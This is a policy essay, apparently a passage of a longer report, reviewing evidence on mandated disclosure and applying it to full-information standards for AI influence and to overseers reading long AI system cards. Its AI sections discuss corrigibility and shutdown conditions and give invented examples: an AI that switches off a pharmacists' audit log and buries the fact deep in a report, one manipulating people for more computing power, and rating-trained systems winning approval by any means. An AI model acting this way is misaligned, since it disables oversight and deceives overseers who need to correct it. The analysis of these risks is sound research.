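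The hospital figures matter most, because higher scores alone don't prove that kitchens got cleaner. After the county introduced the cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B. But hospital admissions are an unreliable measure too. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 food-related admissions a year, so a 20% fall is about 60 to 90 people, and one outbreak can easily create or hide a change of that size.

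Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital data back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch, and egg producers then tightened their safety practices. Neighboring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, but its salmonella rate fell just as much.

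| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect of these imaginary grades was a fall in admissions of about 24%, compared with about 27% for the real ones in the same data. When they compared Los Angeles with its neighbours instead of the whole state, and corrected a flaw in the statistical model, the estimated benefit disappeared.

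A modest benefit is still possible, because in the corrected model covering the longest period, the 95% confidence interval for mandatory grades ranges from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers and restaurants reacted to the grades still stands.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accepted that the decline was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have made food safer across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that any benefit should have appeared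 in Los Angeles first. The outbreak is the better explanation because it also accounts for the fall in illness between 1994 and 1997, when there were no new grades.

New York City's grades, introduced in 2010, have a similar problem. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections then fell 5.3% a year faster in the city than in the rest of the state. But the city also changed how often it inspected, raised the risk of fines and offered more training. In a second comparison, infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% in the surrounding counties. Firestone and Hedberg think commuters and visitors may have benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city. Given the Los Angeles evidence, a cause common to the whole region seems at least as likely.

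The grades were most effective at getting customers to look and act. A letter takes a second to read, and the customer can walk on to the next restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a similar effect online, after San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to restaurants with higher scores. A special alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

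### Calorie counts, fat labels and pictures of disease

Calorie counts on menus are almost as easy to read as a letter grade, but they change people's choices less. The Cochrane review *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke et al., 2025) estimated that labels reduce the calories people select by 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The 6% fall at Starbucks now looks high. A customer may still want a muffin after learning that it has 450 calories, but hardly anybody wants to eat food from a dirty kitchen.

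Labels on salad dressing had a clearer effect on sales. Before a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory in the US, producers typically labelled their low-fat dressings and left the high-fat ones unlabelled. Bubb reports research by Mathios in which sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels became compulsory, so many shoppers had apparently not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat. If the labels caused the fall, rather than a change in taste, they worked because they gave shoppers a fact that many wanted and producers had withheld.

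Graphic warnings on cigarettes seem to change behaviour more than any other disclosure in this section, though not by informing people. Bubb cites an estimate that Canada's picture warnings, adopted in 2000, reduced the share of people who smoke by 12% to 20%. Smokers had widely ignored the older written warnings in the US. To examine whether pictures make smokers' beliefs more accurate, Bubb uses a survey that asked how many of every 100 smokers would die of a smoking-related illness. The correct answer is about 50, and 41.5% of smokers guessed too low. A frightening picture that raises everyone's estimate therefore moves 41.5% of smokers closer to the truth and the other 58.5% further from it.

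The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, wrote in 1994 that the main aim of tobacco regulation was to discourage smoking and not "to promote informed choice". The pictures probably achieve that aim, but this is not evidence that disclosure can produce well-informed decisions. A government also has to decide what people ought to choose before it uses them.

### When the discloser reacts to being seen

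In the US, factories have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Few people living near a factory are likely to look them up. But Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that polluting companies' shares fell when the first figures came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

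Journalists and investors read the register and managers acted in response, so a neighbour who had never heard of it could still end up breathing cleaner air. However, companies estimate their own releases, so some of the reported reduction may not have happened. Stricter environmental laws also came in during these years and may explain part of the reduction, although comparing companies with others in the same industry removes some of that influence.

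A discloser can also react in ways that hurt the people the disclosure is meant to protect. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that the report cards shifted surgery towards healthier patients. Ho and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that the cards reduced social welfare because hospitals selected their patients.

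An invented example shows the temptation. A surgeon operates on 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and on ten who each have a 20% risk. The expected death rate is

(90 × 1% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 2.9%.

If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest patients, the rate drops to 1% even though the surgeon's skill hasn't improved. Those patients may have needed the operation most. Officials can adjust the published figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon sees warning signs that the adjustment doesn't account for.

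The restaurant grade, the register and the report card all gave disclosers a reason to improve a published figure. Whether the public benefited depended on the easiest way to improve it. A restaurant's easiest way may be to clean its kitchen, unless it can persuade the inspector to give a better grade, while for hospitals it was partly to turn away sicker patients. A regulator planning to publish a score should therefore ask how a discloser could improve it without doing anything useful.

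### Whether to presume that disclosure fails

These cases rule out the claim that every mandated disclosure fails, but not the weaker claim that most do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare mandated disclosure to bloodletting, which doctors were right to give up even before they had anything better. Elsewhere in their book, they accept that mandates "may sometimes help" but say that lawmakers should presume against them.

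Bubb calls this a bias of its own. He would weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure against the alternatives, with no presumption either way, and he expects this would lead to the repeal of many existing mandates. The two sides therefore disagree less about how much disclosure to keep than about who bears the burden of proof.

Bubb prefers the approach of Fung, Graham and Weil, whose book *Full Disclosure* (2007) used 18 case studies to work out what makes disclosure effective. They examined the results of eight in detail and judged six to be moderately or highly effective. Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all mandates work, and Fung, Graham and Weil picked the eight themselves. Their model of good disclosure was the Los Angeles restaurant grade, so the reanalysis has weakened one of their main examples.

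In The Regulatory Review, Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue, without answering Bubb by name, that testing disclosures one at a time can't show how much attention each takes from the rest. The argument is persuasive for one more form at a mortgage closing, but much less so for a letter grade on a restaurant door, which takes almost no attention from anything else. It would be sensible to require more evidence for disclosures that take more of the reader's time, so that a regulator would need strong evidence to add ten pages but less to add a single letter.

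Craswell raises a different objection in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013). Disclosure can help buyers choose among the products on sale, but it can also push sellers to offer better products, which benefits even buyers who read nothing.

The toxic-emissions register is good evidence for Craswell's view, but software licences count against it. Reporters and shareholders read the emissions figures and could do real damage to a company with a bad one, whereas almost nobody read the licences, so sellers had little to fear from readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider generally answer that markets often protect people without any mandate. That is true of many products, but the makers of the fattiest salad dressings did not disclose the fat content until the law required it.

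### The legal force of unread text

Another critic, also writing in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider mistake a symptom for the cause. In the critic's view, unread text harms people because the law treats them as having agreed to it. A company can take away a customer's right to a jury trial, or give itself permission to sell her data, by including a term in a document it knows she won't read.

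The essay's main example is the "yo-yo" car sale. A dealer congratulates the buyer, takes her old car and lets her drive the new one home, but the financing still depends on approval. If the dealer can't find a lender who will accept the terms, he calls the buyer back and presses her to sign a more expensive loan or return the car. By then she has got used to the new car and may have lost the old one. A ban on handing over the keys before the financing is final would help buyers, but a clearer form would hardly help someone who reasonably believes that she has already bought a car.

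Ben-Shahar and Schneider largely agree with their critic about the law. Near the end of their book they write that disclosure alone "should not have legal consequences", and the critic calls this exactly right. They still disagree about emphasis and about what should come next. Radin (2014), in *Dismissing Disclosure?*, points out that many mandates exist because companies wrote harmful fine print. She asks whether customers would have to fend for themselves if the mandates were removed.

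In their essay, Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that nothing has to replace a disclosure rule that doesn't work, but that where a problem is serious, lawmakers should "bite the bullet" and look for a response that will help. The first point is sound, since repealing a useless notice doesn't hurt the customer, but repeal still leaves her with the same bad contract.

The objection applies most strongly to documents that change people's rights, such as licences and online terms. It applies less to figures such as an APR or a hospital's death rate, which are meant to help people choose. Making unread text unenforceable would protect a software buyer from an unfair clause, but it wouldn't help a borrower find the cheaper mortgage.

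### People who read for others

Most people choose a car or a doctor with help from somebody who knows more than they do. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think such intermediaries serve people much better than mandated disclosure does. Their examples include Yelp, health insurers that question drug companies, and Walmart, which asks its suppliers about labour and environmental standards.

The critic in The Regulatory Review replies that intermediaries can be fooled or fail to check. Some businesses pay for favourable Yelp reviews, drug companies have buried bad trial results, and Walmart's contractors have apparently used subcontractors that broke labour laws. These examples don't show how often intermediaries fail, but they do show that an intermediary's judgement depends on the quality of the information it receives.

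Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that intermediaries don't need mandates is plausible when outsiders can observe the facts, as diners can judge food, or when a buyer is large enough to insist on answers, as Walmart is. The claim fails when only the discloser knows the facts. Yelp reviewers can't see how warm a restaurant's fridge is, so the site had to get its hygiene scores from city inspectors. Reporters who wrote about toxic emissions used figures that factories would not have volunteered. In such cases intermediaries use the compulsory data, so the public doesn't have to read it.

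Intermediaries also need a reason to be accurate. A health inspector who raises a score from 89 to 90 pleases the owner and loses nothing. Bubb discusses a 2012 study by Ho, which found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A and that a New York restaurant's score one year had little connection with its later scores. Even customers who understand such grades perfectly learn very little about the kitchen from them.

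Even a sound rating may not change many people's choices. Ho and colleagues cite research on report cards for US nursing homes, which found that patients did choose higher-rated homes but the effect was "minimal". Someone leaving hospital in a hurry may have only one nearby home with a free bed.

### Inspections, fines and bans

A city could inspect restaurants without publishing grades. Bubb suggests fining or closing those that do badly, which would protect customers without requiring them to read anything. An advantage of grades is that they leave room for unusual cases, because customers can decide for themselves whether a violation matters. The expensive New York restaurant Per Se lost its A partly for keeping hot food below 140 degrees Fahrenheit, and a newspaper columnist complained that the temperature rules were incompatible with first-class cooking.

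The evidence doesn't settle which approach makes people healthier. New York changed its fines and its publicity at the same time. Los Angeles had inspected restaurants for years before it introduced grades, and scores rose when the results became public, but illness data can't confirm that kitchens improved. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions vary too erratically for a trial to reliably detect even a 20% benefit.

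Display may not have to be compulsory. Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants choose whether to display their hygiene grade cards, and Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene scores between those cities and the ones that required display. They caution that restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory, and most of those cities did require it within a year.

One advantage of direct rules is that officials can predict their effects. When the US government tightened its fuel-economy standards and redesigned the fuel-economy labels on new cars, it could estimate how much fuel the standards would save, but the Environmental Protection Agency admitted that it might not know how the labels would affect purchases until they were in use. Bubb concludes that when experts are confident about the right choice for nearly everyone, a rule that imposes it will often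 do better than a label that encourages it. He suggests banning expensive actively managed funds from retirement plans. The limits on credit card fees support his view, since they saved borrowers far more than the disclosure in the same act.

But bans work badly where people reasonably want different things, as patients do when they choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Bans also depend on enforcement. Many American smokers began as minors, although shops were not allowed to sell them cigarettes.

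### Making companies prove that customers understand

Willis, in *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), proposes regulating what customers understand instead of what disclosure documents say. The law would require a bank to show, through independent tests of its own customers, that enough of them understood the important costs and risks of what they had bought. The bank could choose how to meet that standard, whether with a form, a video, a conversation or a simpler product.

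This would reverse the incentive behind strategic complexity, because a lender that profits from a confusing fee would have to explain it or drop it. The test also measures what real customers know after all the advertising, paperwork and sales talk, which a laboratory test of a single form can't do. The sample need not be large. If the pass mark is 80%, a test of 400 randomly chosen customers will usually give a result within four percentage points of the true figure.

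No study has yet shown what such a duty would achieve. The START trial of consent forms showed that testing people on this scale is practical. But a company could coach its customers, so the tester would have to keep changing the questions.

The report cards for heart surgery suggest a more serious risk, which is that a bank required to reach a pass mark could raise its score by turning away people who find financial documents difficult, just as a hospital could improve its figures by refusing very sick patients. Regulators would need to monitor who was losing access to credit as well as how the remaining customers scored. Some buyers would also pass the test and still choose badly. Most of the investors who received a page listing the fees of near-identical funds did not pick the cheapest ones. For products that almost nobody should buy, a limit or a ban would still protect people more reliably.

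## What the record implies for full-information standards of AI influence

AI advisers raise a harder version of the problem Willis wants banks to solve. They affect their users' opinions and choices in every conversation, and someone has to decide which effects are acceptable. One answer is the full-information standard, which permits any influence the user would accept if fully informed.

Several definitions of manipulation contain something like this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with honest argument that leads people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs", though it adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that people who know an AI is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it are being persuaded, not manipulated.

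The standard is attractive mainly because it permits influence people want. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The system exists to change what the student believes, so a ban on all deliberate influence would make it useless.

### Why alignment researchers want such a test

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Many want systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their overseers. But a system that obeys every shutdown order is still out of control if it can persuade its overseer not to give one.

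Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. To leave the person in control, the chatbot must stop when told to and must not inappropriately influence the decision to tell it. They turn this into three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system always shuts down when the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the system continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
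- **Caution:** shutting the system down leaves the person no worse off than some neutral level, so the system can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system benefits a person on average if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the system to stop, and the obedient system does. The expected result is therefore at least as good as stopping every time, and caution guarantees that stopping does no net harm.

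These conditions don't rule out all manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, a system cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm. A full-information standard could separate the two, since an informed person would presumably accept the cure and object to the manipulation.

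One apparently simpler approach is to build a system that is indifferent to what its overseer decides. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed a version called utility indifference, in which the system receives a compensating reward if the overseer shuts it down, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the order. A later method has the system prepare for a shutdown order while ignoring its own effect on whether the order comes. Carey and Everitt point out that this method gives the system no incentive to inform the overseer properly. She needs to know about the system's faults, but telling her about them will influence her decision, and the system is designed to ignore that influence.

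Another option is to compare what people want with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms suggested this in 2024 as a stopgap, and accepted that it would discourage an AI from giving even good advice. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) objects that plain facts can also change what a person wants. So researchers need a test that distinguishes acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

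### Three readings of "fully informed"

"When fully informed" can mean at least three things. On the delivery reading, the person only has to have been given the information. On the comprehension reading, they have to have understood it. On the acceptance reading, the question is whether the person would accept the influence if they understood it, whatever they actually know.

Medical ethics distinguishes the first two. *Prenatal Screening, Reproductive Choice, and Public Health* rejects the undemanding view that doctors have done their duty once they provide the relevant information in a reasonable form. One reason is that the purpose of providing information is unclear if nobody has to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the usual requirement as full disclosure to a patient who "understands fully all that has been disclosed".

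The acceptance reading resembles a common definition of manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of tricking a patient into a procedure they would not otherwise have undergone.

### One approval judged three ways

In an invented example, an AI system that will order drugs for a group of hospitals drafts a 200-page report on its own safety tests and recommends approval. On page 143, the system accurately discloses that in three of 100 test runs it switched off the log that pharmacists use to check its orders. The overseer reads 30 pages, misses page 143 and approves the system. She would have refused if she had understood that it had switched off the log.

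The report's influence on her is legitimate on the delivery reading, because she had page 143. It is illegitimate on the comprehension reading, because she didn't know about the log, and on the acceptance reading, because she would have objected if she had known. Small changes to the story would make the influence legitimate on one of these last two readings but not the other.

| What happened | Delivered? | Understood? | Would she accept the influence if informed? |
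|---|---|---|---|
| She missed the switched-off log and would have refused | Yes | No | No |
| She missed only a trivial fault in the log's date format | Yes | No | Yes |
| She knew about the log, but the system had spent months convincing her that logs don't matter | Yes | Yes | It depends when she is asked |

In the last case, today's overseer is content with something that might have appalled them a year ago. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is by definition happy to have been brainwashed, so the earlier answer deserves more weight.

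Someone can also accept a decision but object to the influence that led to it. Suppose the overseer would have approved the system even after learning about the log, because she could have had the fault repaired first. She might still object to a report that put the fact on page 143. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a theory by Massimo Renzo that allows for this objection. He holds that people can be victims of manipulation even when they do what they have good reason to do, if the manipulator gets them to do it for the wrong reason.

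### Why delivery is not enough

The standard is meant to keep people in control of their own decisions, but the evidence on disclosure shows that delivering information often fails to do this. A standard that required only delivery would count software shoppers who never opened a licence and investors who missed changes in annual reports as fully informed.

The delivery reading also rewards padding. If the system added 400 pages of true but unimportant material, the overseer would be even less likely to see the page about the log, but the report would still pass.

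This can happen without anyone intending it. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses software that tests several web designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That design may be manipulative even though no one chose it for that reason. Similarly, a developer who trained a system to write reports that win approval could end up with very long reports because overseers approved them more often.

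The hospitals have a system that switches off its log, whether or not the overseer is to blame for missing the fact. A defender of the delivery reading could say she is, because reading the report was her job, and may be right. In Carey and Everitt's terms, she was not vigilant, since she approved when the information she had called for a refusal. Their guarantee fails in that case.

### What it costs to secure understanding

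The comprehension reading survives this evidence but is expensive to satisfy. Even the best form in the 2026 consent trial left its readers with about a fifth of the answers wrong. The problem grows with the number of facts. If a decision depends on ten facts and the overseer has an independent 90% chance of grasping each, her chance of grasping all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

To have a 95% chance of grasping all ten, she would need a 99.5% chance on each.

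Checking that you have understood what might be wrong with an AI's answer may be worth the effort before a single important approval, but not in everyday chatbot use. Someone who asks an AI 100 questions a day and spends one minute on this check after each answer would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on it.

Even understanding may not be enough. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses Davis's view that patients have been informed of something if a doctor disclosed it and they understood it, but are informed of it only if they also believe it. The overseer might read page 143, understand every word and dismiss the result as a measurement error. A doctor's duty normally ends once the patient understands, but the paper says that for the most important facts, such as the risks of a clinical trial, doctors must also try to correct false beliefs. An AI with the same duty would have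 to try to change the overseer's mind, which is a stronger influence than giving her a report.

People can also understand and believe everything and still act under pressure. In Klenk's example, a subscription is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, and customers often know what the company is doing to them. Understanding is therefore not sufficient for legitimate influence, and the trivial fault in the date format shows that complete understanding is not necessary.

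### What an approval reveals

The evidence on disclosure can't refute the acceptance reading, because that reading is about what a hypothetical informed person would accept. Most buyers might have accepted the terms of a software licence if they had understood them, even if none of them ever opened it.

But anyone who applies this reading needs evidence of what people would accept. The easiest evidence to collect is what they do accept after receiving the information, such as the forms they sign and the systems they approve. This evidence is usually weak because, as the record shows, disclosure often fails to inform the people who receive it.

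Suppose that an overseer grasps the decisive fact with probability r. If she would accept the system when informed, she approves it. If she wouldn't, she refuses when she grasps the fact and approves when she misses it. Seeing her approval then changes the odds that she would accept the system when informed as follows:

odds after = odds before ÷ (1 − r).

If the odds start even and r is 5%, her approval raises the probability from 50% to only about 51%. If r is 90%, it rises to about 91%. Collecting more approvals doesn't solve the problem, because when r is 5%, 95% of overseers will approve a system that none of them would accept if informed.

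In this simple model, a refusal is much better evidence of understanding than an approval, because only overseers who have grasped the fact refuse. Real people also refuse out of general caution, as some who turned down NameDrop's terms may have. Asking overseers whether they feel well informed wouldn't help much, since readers of consent forms felt well informed whatever they had missed.

Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their answers and then training the systems to earn higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win approval by any available means. They mention that language models often sound authoritative even when wrong, and that this tone may have fooled the people rating them. A developer who treated every rating as an informed judgment would then be training the system on the raters' mistakes.

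With more effort, researchers could get better evidence by choosing overseers at random, teaching them the important facts thoroughly, checking that they understood, and then asking whether they would accept the influence. If 40 out of 50 said yes, the true share among similar overseers would probably be within about 11 percentage points of 80%. The researchers could use this result for many decisions of the same kind. However, it would describe overseers in general rather than the one who approved the system, and it would depend on who did the teaching.

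### Measuring influence against an idealised copy

Byrnes considers a more ambitious baseline, which is what a person would eventually conclude alone, given infinite time and good conditions for reflection. By this standard, an AI counsels the person if it moves them towards those conclusions and manipulates them if it moves them away. The baseline differs from full information because it allows the person time to reconsider their goals as well as the facts.

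Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. The copy's reflection may have no definite result, and a person with infinite time might go mad. Many people might never reach true beliefs, however well they reflected. He also asks whether such an AI would still accept correction today. If it was confident about what the overseer's copy would conclude, it might see her actual order to shut down as a mistake. He knows of no training method that would give an AI this goal.

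Another difficulty is that the test depends only on the direction in which the person moves. Suppose an AI invents an alarming story to make the overseer refuse a dangerous system. Her idealised copy would also refuse, so the lie counts as counsel. She would still have good reason to object to it. Klenk's criterion handles this case better. He calls influence manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain why the influencer chose that method.

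The disclosure studies provide almost no evidence about what an idealised copy of the overseer would decide, because their participants had only minutes or hours to think. There is also no obvious way to calculate the copy's verdict. Carey and Everitt face a similar problem with vigilance, which they define in terms of the person's true interests. If engineers could write those interests down, they could build a system to serve those interests directly and would have much less need for the person's instructions. Likewise, an AI that could work out the idealised copy's verdict would have little reason to ask the overseer anything.

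### Could an AI explain better than a form?

An AI could use test and feedback, the method described earlier for consent forms, to teach the overseer what she needs to know without taking up staff time. If each round removed half of her remaining misunderstandings, four rounds would raise her chance of grasping all ten facts from 35% to about 94%. That figure is hypothetical, but the results on plain language and the arguments for test and feedback give some reason to expect an AI explanation to inform her better than a 200-page report.

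Byrnes agrees that people need AI systems that explain things well, and he considers this the most important use of advanced AI. But he argues that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands it. A good teacher notices where the listener is confused and works out how to correct the confusion. An AI that does this chooses its words for their effect on the listener's beliefs, and what people believe affects what they want.

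An AI's explanation to its overseer also influences her, so the full-information standard must apply to the explanation too. If she needs the explanation before her approval counts as informed, someone must ask whether she would accept it if she were fully informed about how the AI chose it. A second explanation from the same AI would raise the same question.

An AI that tells only the truth may still manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, but people can scrutinise only the evidence they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that choosing which true facts to present might be manipulative, and that patients may be more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". Every explanation has to put something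 first, but that doesn't excuse an AI that chooses the order to get an approval.

AI explanations may still be useful despite this argument. An AI can aim to help its overseer understand a system or to win her approval, and outsiders can test which effect its explanations have. They could have the AI explain some systems with a decisive fault and some without one, then compare the approval rates. If overseers approve 90% of the sound systems and 20% of the faulty ones, the explanations are helping them judge, whereas rates of 90% and 85% would mean the explanations are mostly winning approval. Someone other than the AI's developer should choose the systems. Disclosing the AI's aim may also help, as it did in the experiment where an intent card roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect.

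A test like this would miss slow changes in what the overseer cares about. If an AI gradually convinced her that switched-off logs are harmless, she would no longer count that fault as decisive. Byrnes worries most about this kind of drift, and he doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely enough to prevent it.

### Adequate information instead of full information

Doctors faced a version of this problem long before AI, since no patient understands everything about an operation. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave an influential answer in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). *“The angel of the house” in the realm of ART*, a paper on egg donation, summarises their view that people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, so Faden and Beauchamp require substantial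 understanding, which covers the important facts about a decision and its foreseeable results, but not every relevant fact.

This standard suits the drug-ordering system well, because the overseer needs to know about the switched-off log but not about the date format. The condition about controlling influences also covers problems that more information wouldn't solve, such as a system that wears the overseer down until she approves.

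The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a deeper reason not to demand full information. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), she argues that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the action involves or causes. An overseer who agrees that a system may order drugs has not agreed that it may read patients' psychiatric records, even if it needs them to do the job. No description, however long, covers everything, so O'Neill calls completely specific consent an illusion. She thinks consent procedures exist to protect people from deception and coercion, and should let them control how much information they receive and withdraw their consent later.

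O'Neill and Neil Manson treat consent as a waiver, which *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes as setting aside particular protections in a limited way and for a particular purpose. On this view, an approval can permit a hospital to use the system without showing that the overseer would endorse everything the system does. According to *Advance research directives*, some writers go further and separate the validity of consent from how much the patient understands. They treat consent as an act of communication that changes what other people may do. That may be a reasonable account of permission, but it makes an approval even weaker evidence for the acceptance reading.

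Under a standard of adequate information, someone still has to decide which facts are important. *Do Physicians Have a Duty to Discuss Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs* describes three rules that medicine has used. Doctors once had to disclose what other doctors would consider relevant. Many countries now require them to disclose what a reasonable person would need to know, and a third rule requires them to disclose what the individual patient would want to know. The first rule is a poor model for AI because it would let developers decide what overseers hear about the developers' products. The third fits the acceptance reading best, but an AI that learned each overseer's concerns to inform her could use the same knowledge to steer her.

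The reasonable-person rule is probably the safest starting point. Before the system writes its report, people independent of its developer could list the findings that would lead a competent overseer to refuse. They could then check that the actual overseer understands each listed finding that the tests turned up. They would still have to guess what would change her mind, and they might leave something out, but guessing about 10 or 20 specific facts is much easier than predicting what a person who knew everything would decide.

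## What the record implies for overseers who receive long technical AI reports

A list of ten or twenty decisive findings would suit the hospital overseer because she has one decision to make. Real overseers mostly work from documents that developers write for everyone at once, including regulators, customers, journalists and other researchers. The main one is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's capabilities, tests and risks.

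No published study appears to have measured how well officials understand system cards, so any judgement about their comprehension has to rely on comparisons with other readers and other documents. These comparisons can suggest where officials are likely to misunderstand a system card, but not how often they do.

### What overseers receive

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 is typical of the longer technical AI reports. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful requests, the model's alignment, its possible welfare and its scores on dozens of benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute ran others.

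Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models and appear on a separate schedule. Each system card explains how the new model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report, so an official who wants to know why the company considers a risk low may need to read both.

Other developers divide the material differently. Google DeepMind puts its full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to an earlier model's card for known limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* relies on the original GPT-5.6 card for the details of safeguards. These documents are short partly because readers have to find some of the details in other documents, which was also the weakness of the two-page bank privacy notice.

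State laws require further filings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a reporting law.

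Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on each of their most advanced models. The AI Office can demand more information, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. Anthropic describes how it meets the Californian and European requirements in a separate compliance framework.

### How long the reading takes

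The table compares three of Anthropic's 2026 system cards with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which reports on tests under the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Page counts come from the documents' own numbering. Word counts are estimated at 6.5 characters a word, including spaces, and reading times assume 250 words a minute, the speed McDonald and Cranor used for privacy policies.

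| Document | Pages | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 317 | 90,000 | 6 hours |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 210 | 60,000 | 4 hours |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 193 | 53,000 | 3½ hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 79 | 22,000 | 1½ hours |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | 25 | 10,000 | 40 minutes |

For a year of releases, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online comparison tool, lists 26 models dated from November 2025 to September 2026. Two of them share a card, so that makes about 25 documents. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026), Campsie, Hall and wisdom, who built the tool, report collecting about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards, or 21,600 words each. The system cards among them averaged 30,700 words. Twenty-five documents would therefore take between

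25 × 21,600 ÷ 250 ≈ 36 hours and 25 × 30,700 ÷ 250 ≈ 51 hours.

This estimate leaves out Risk Reports, legal filings and some long system cards, such as the 212-page card for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026). It also assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is a speed for ordinary prose. People in McDonald and Cranor's test took more than twice the estimated reading time to answer five simple questions about a policy. At that rate, the higher figure would be about 120 hours.

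Even 120 hours is only three working weeks, half the time an ordinary internet user would need to read a year of privacy policies. A regulator with a few full-time specialists can read everything, so length alone is a weak excuse for not doing so. Length is a serious problem for a minister, company director or legislator, who may spend only an hour on a new model. It is also a problem when cards are published close together. Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, a 317-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and a card for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June.

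### Whether the cards should be shorter

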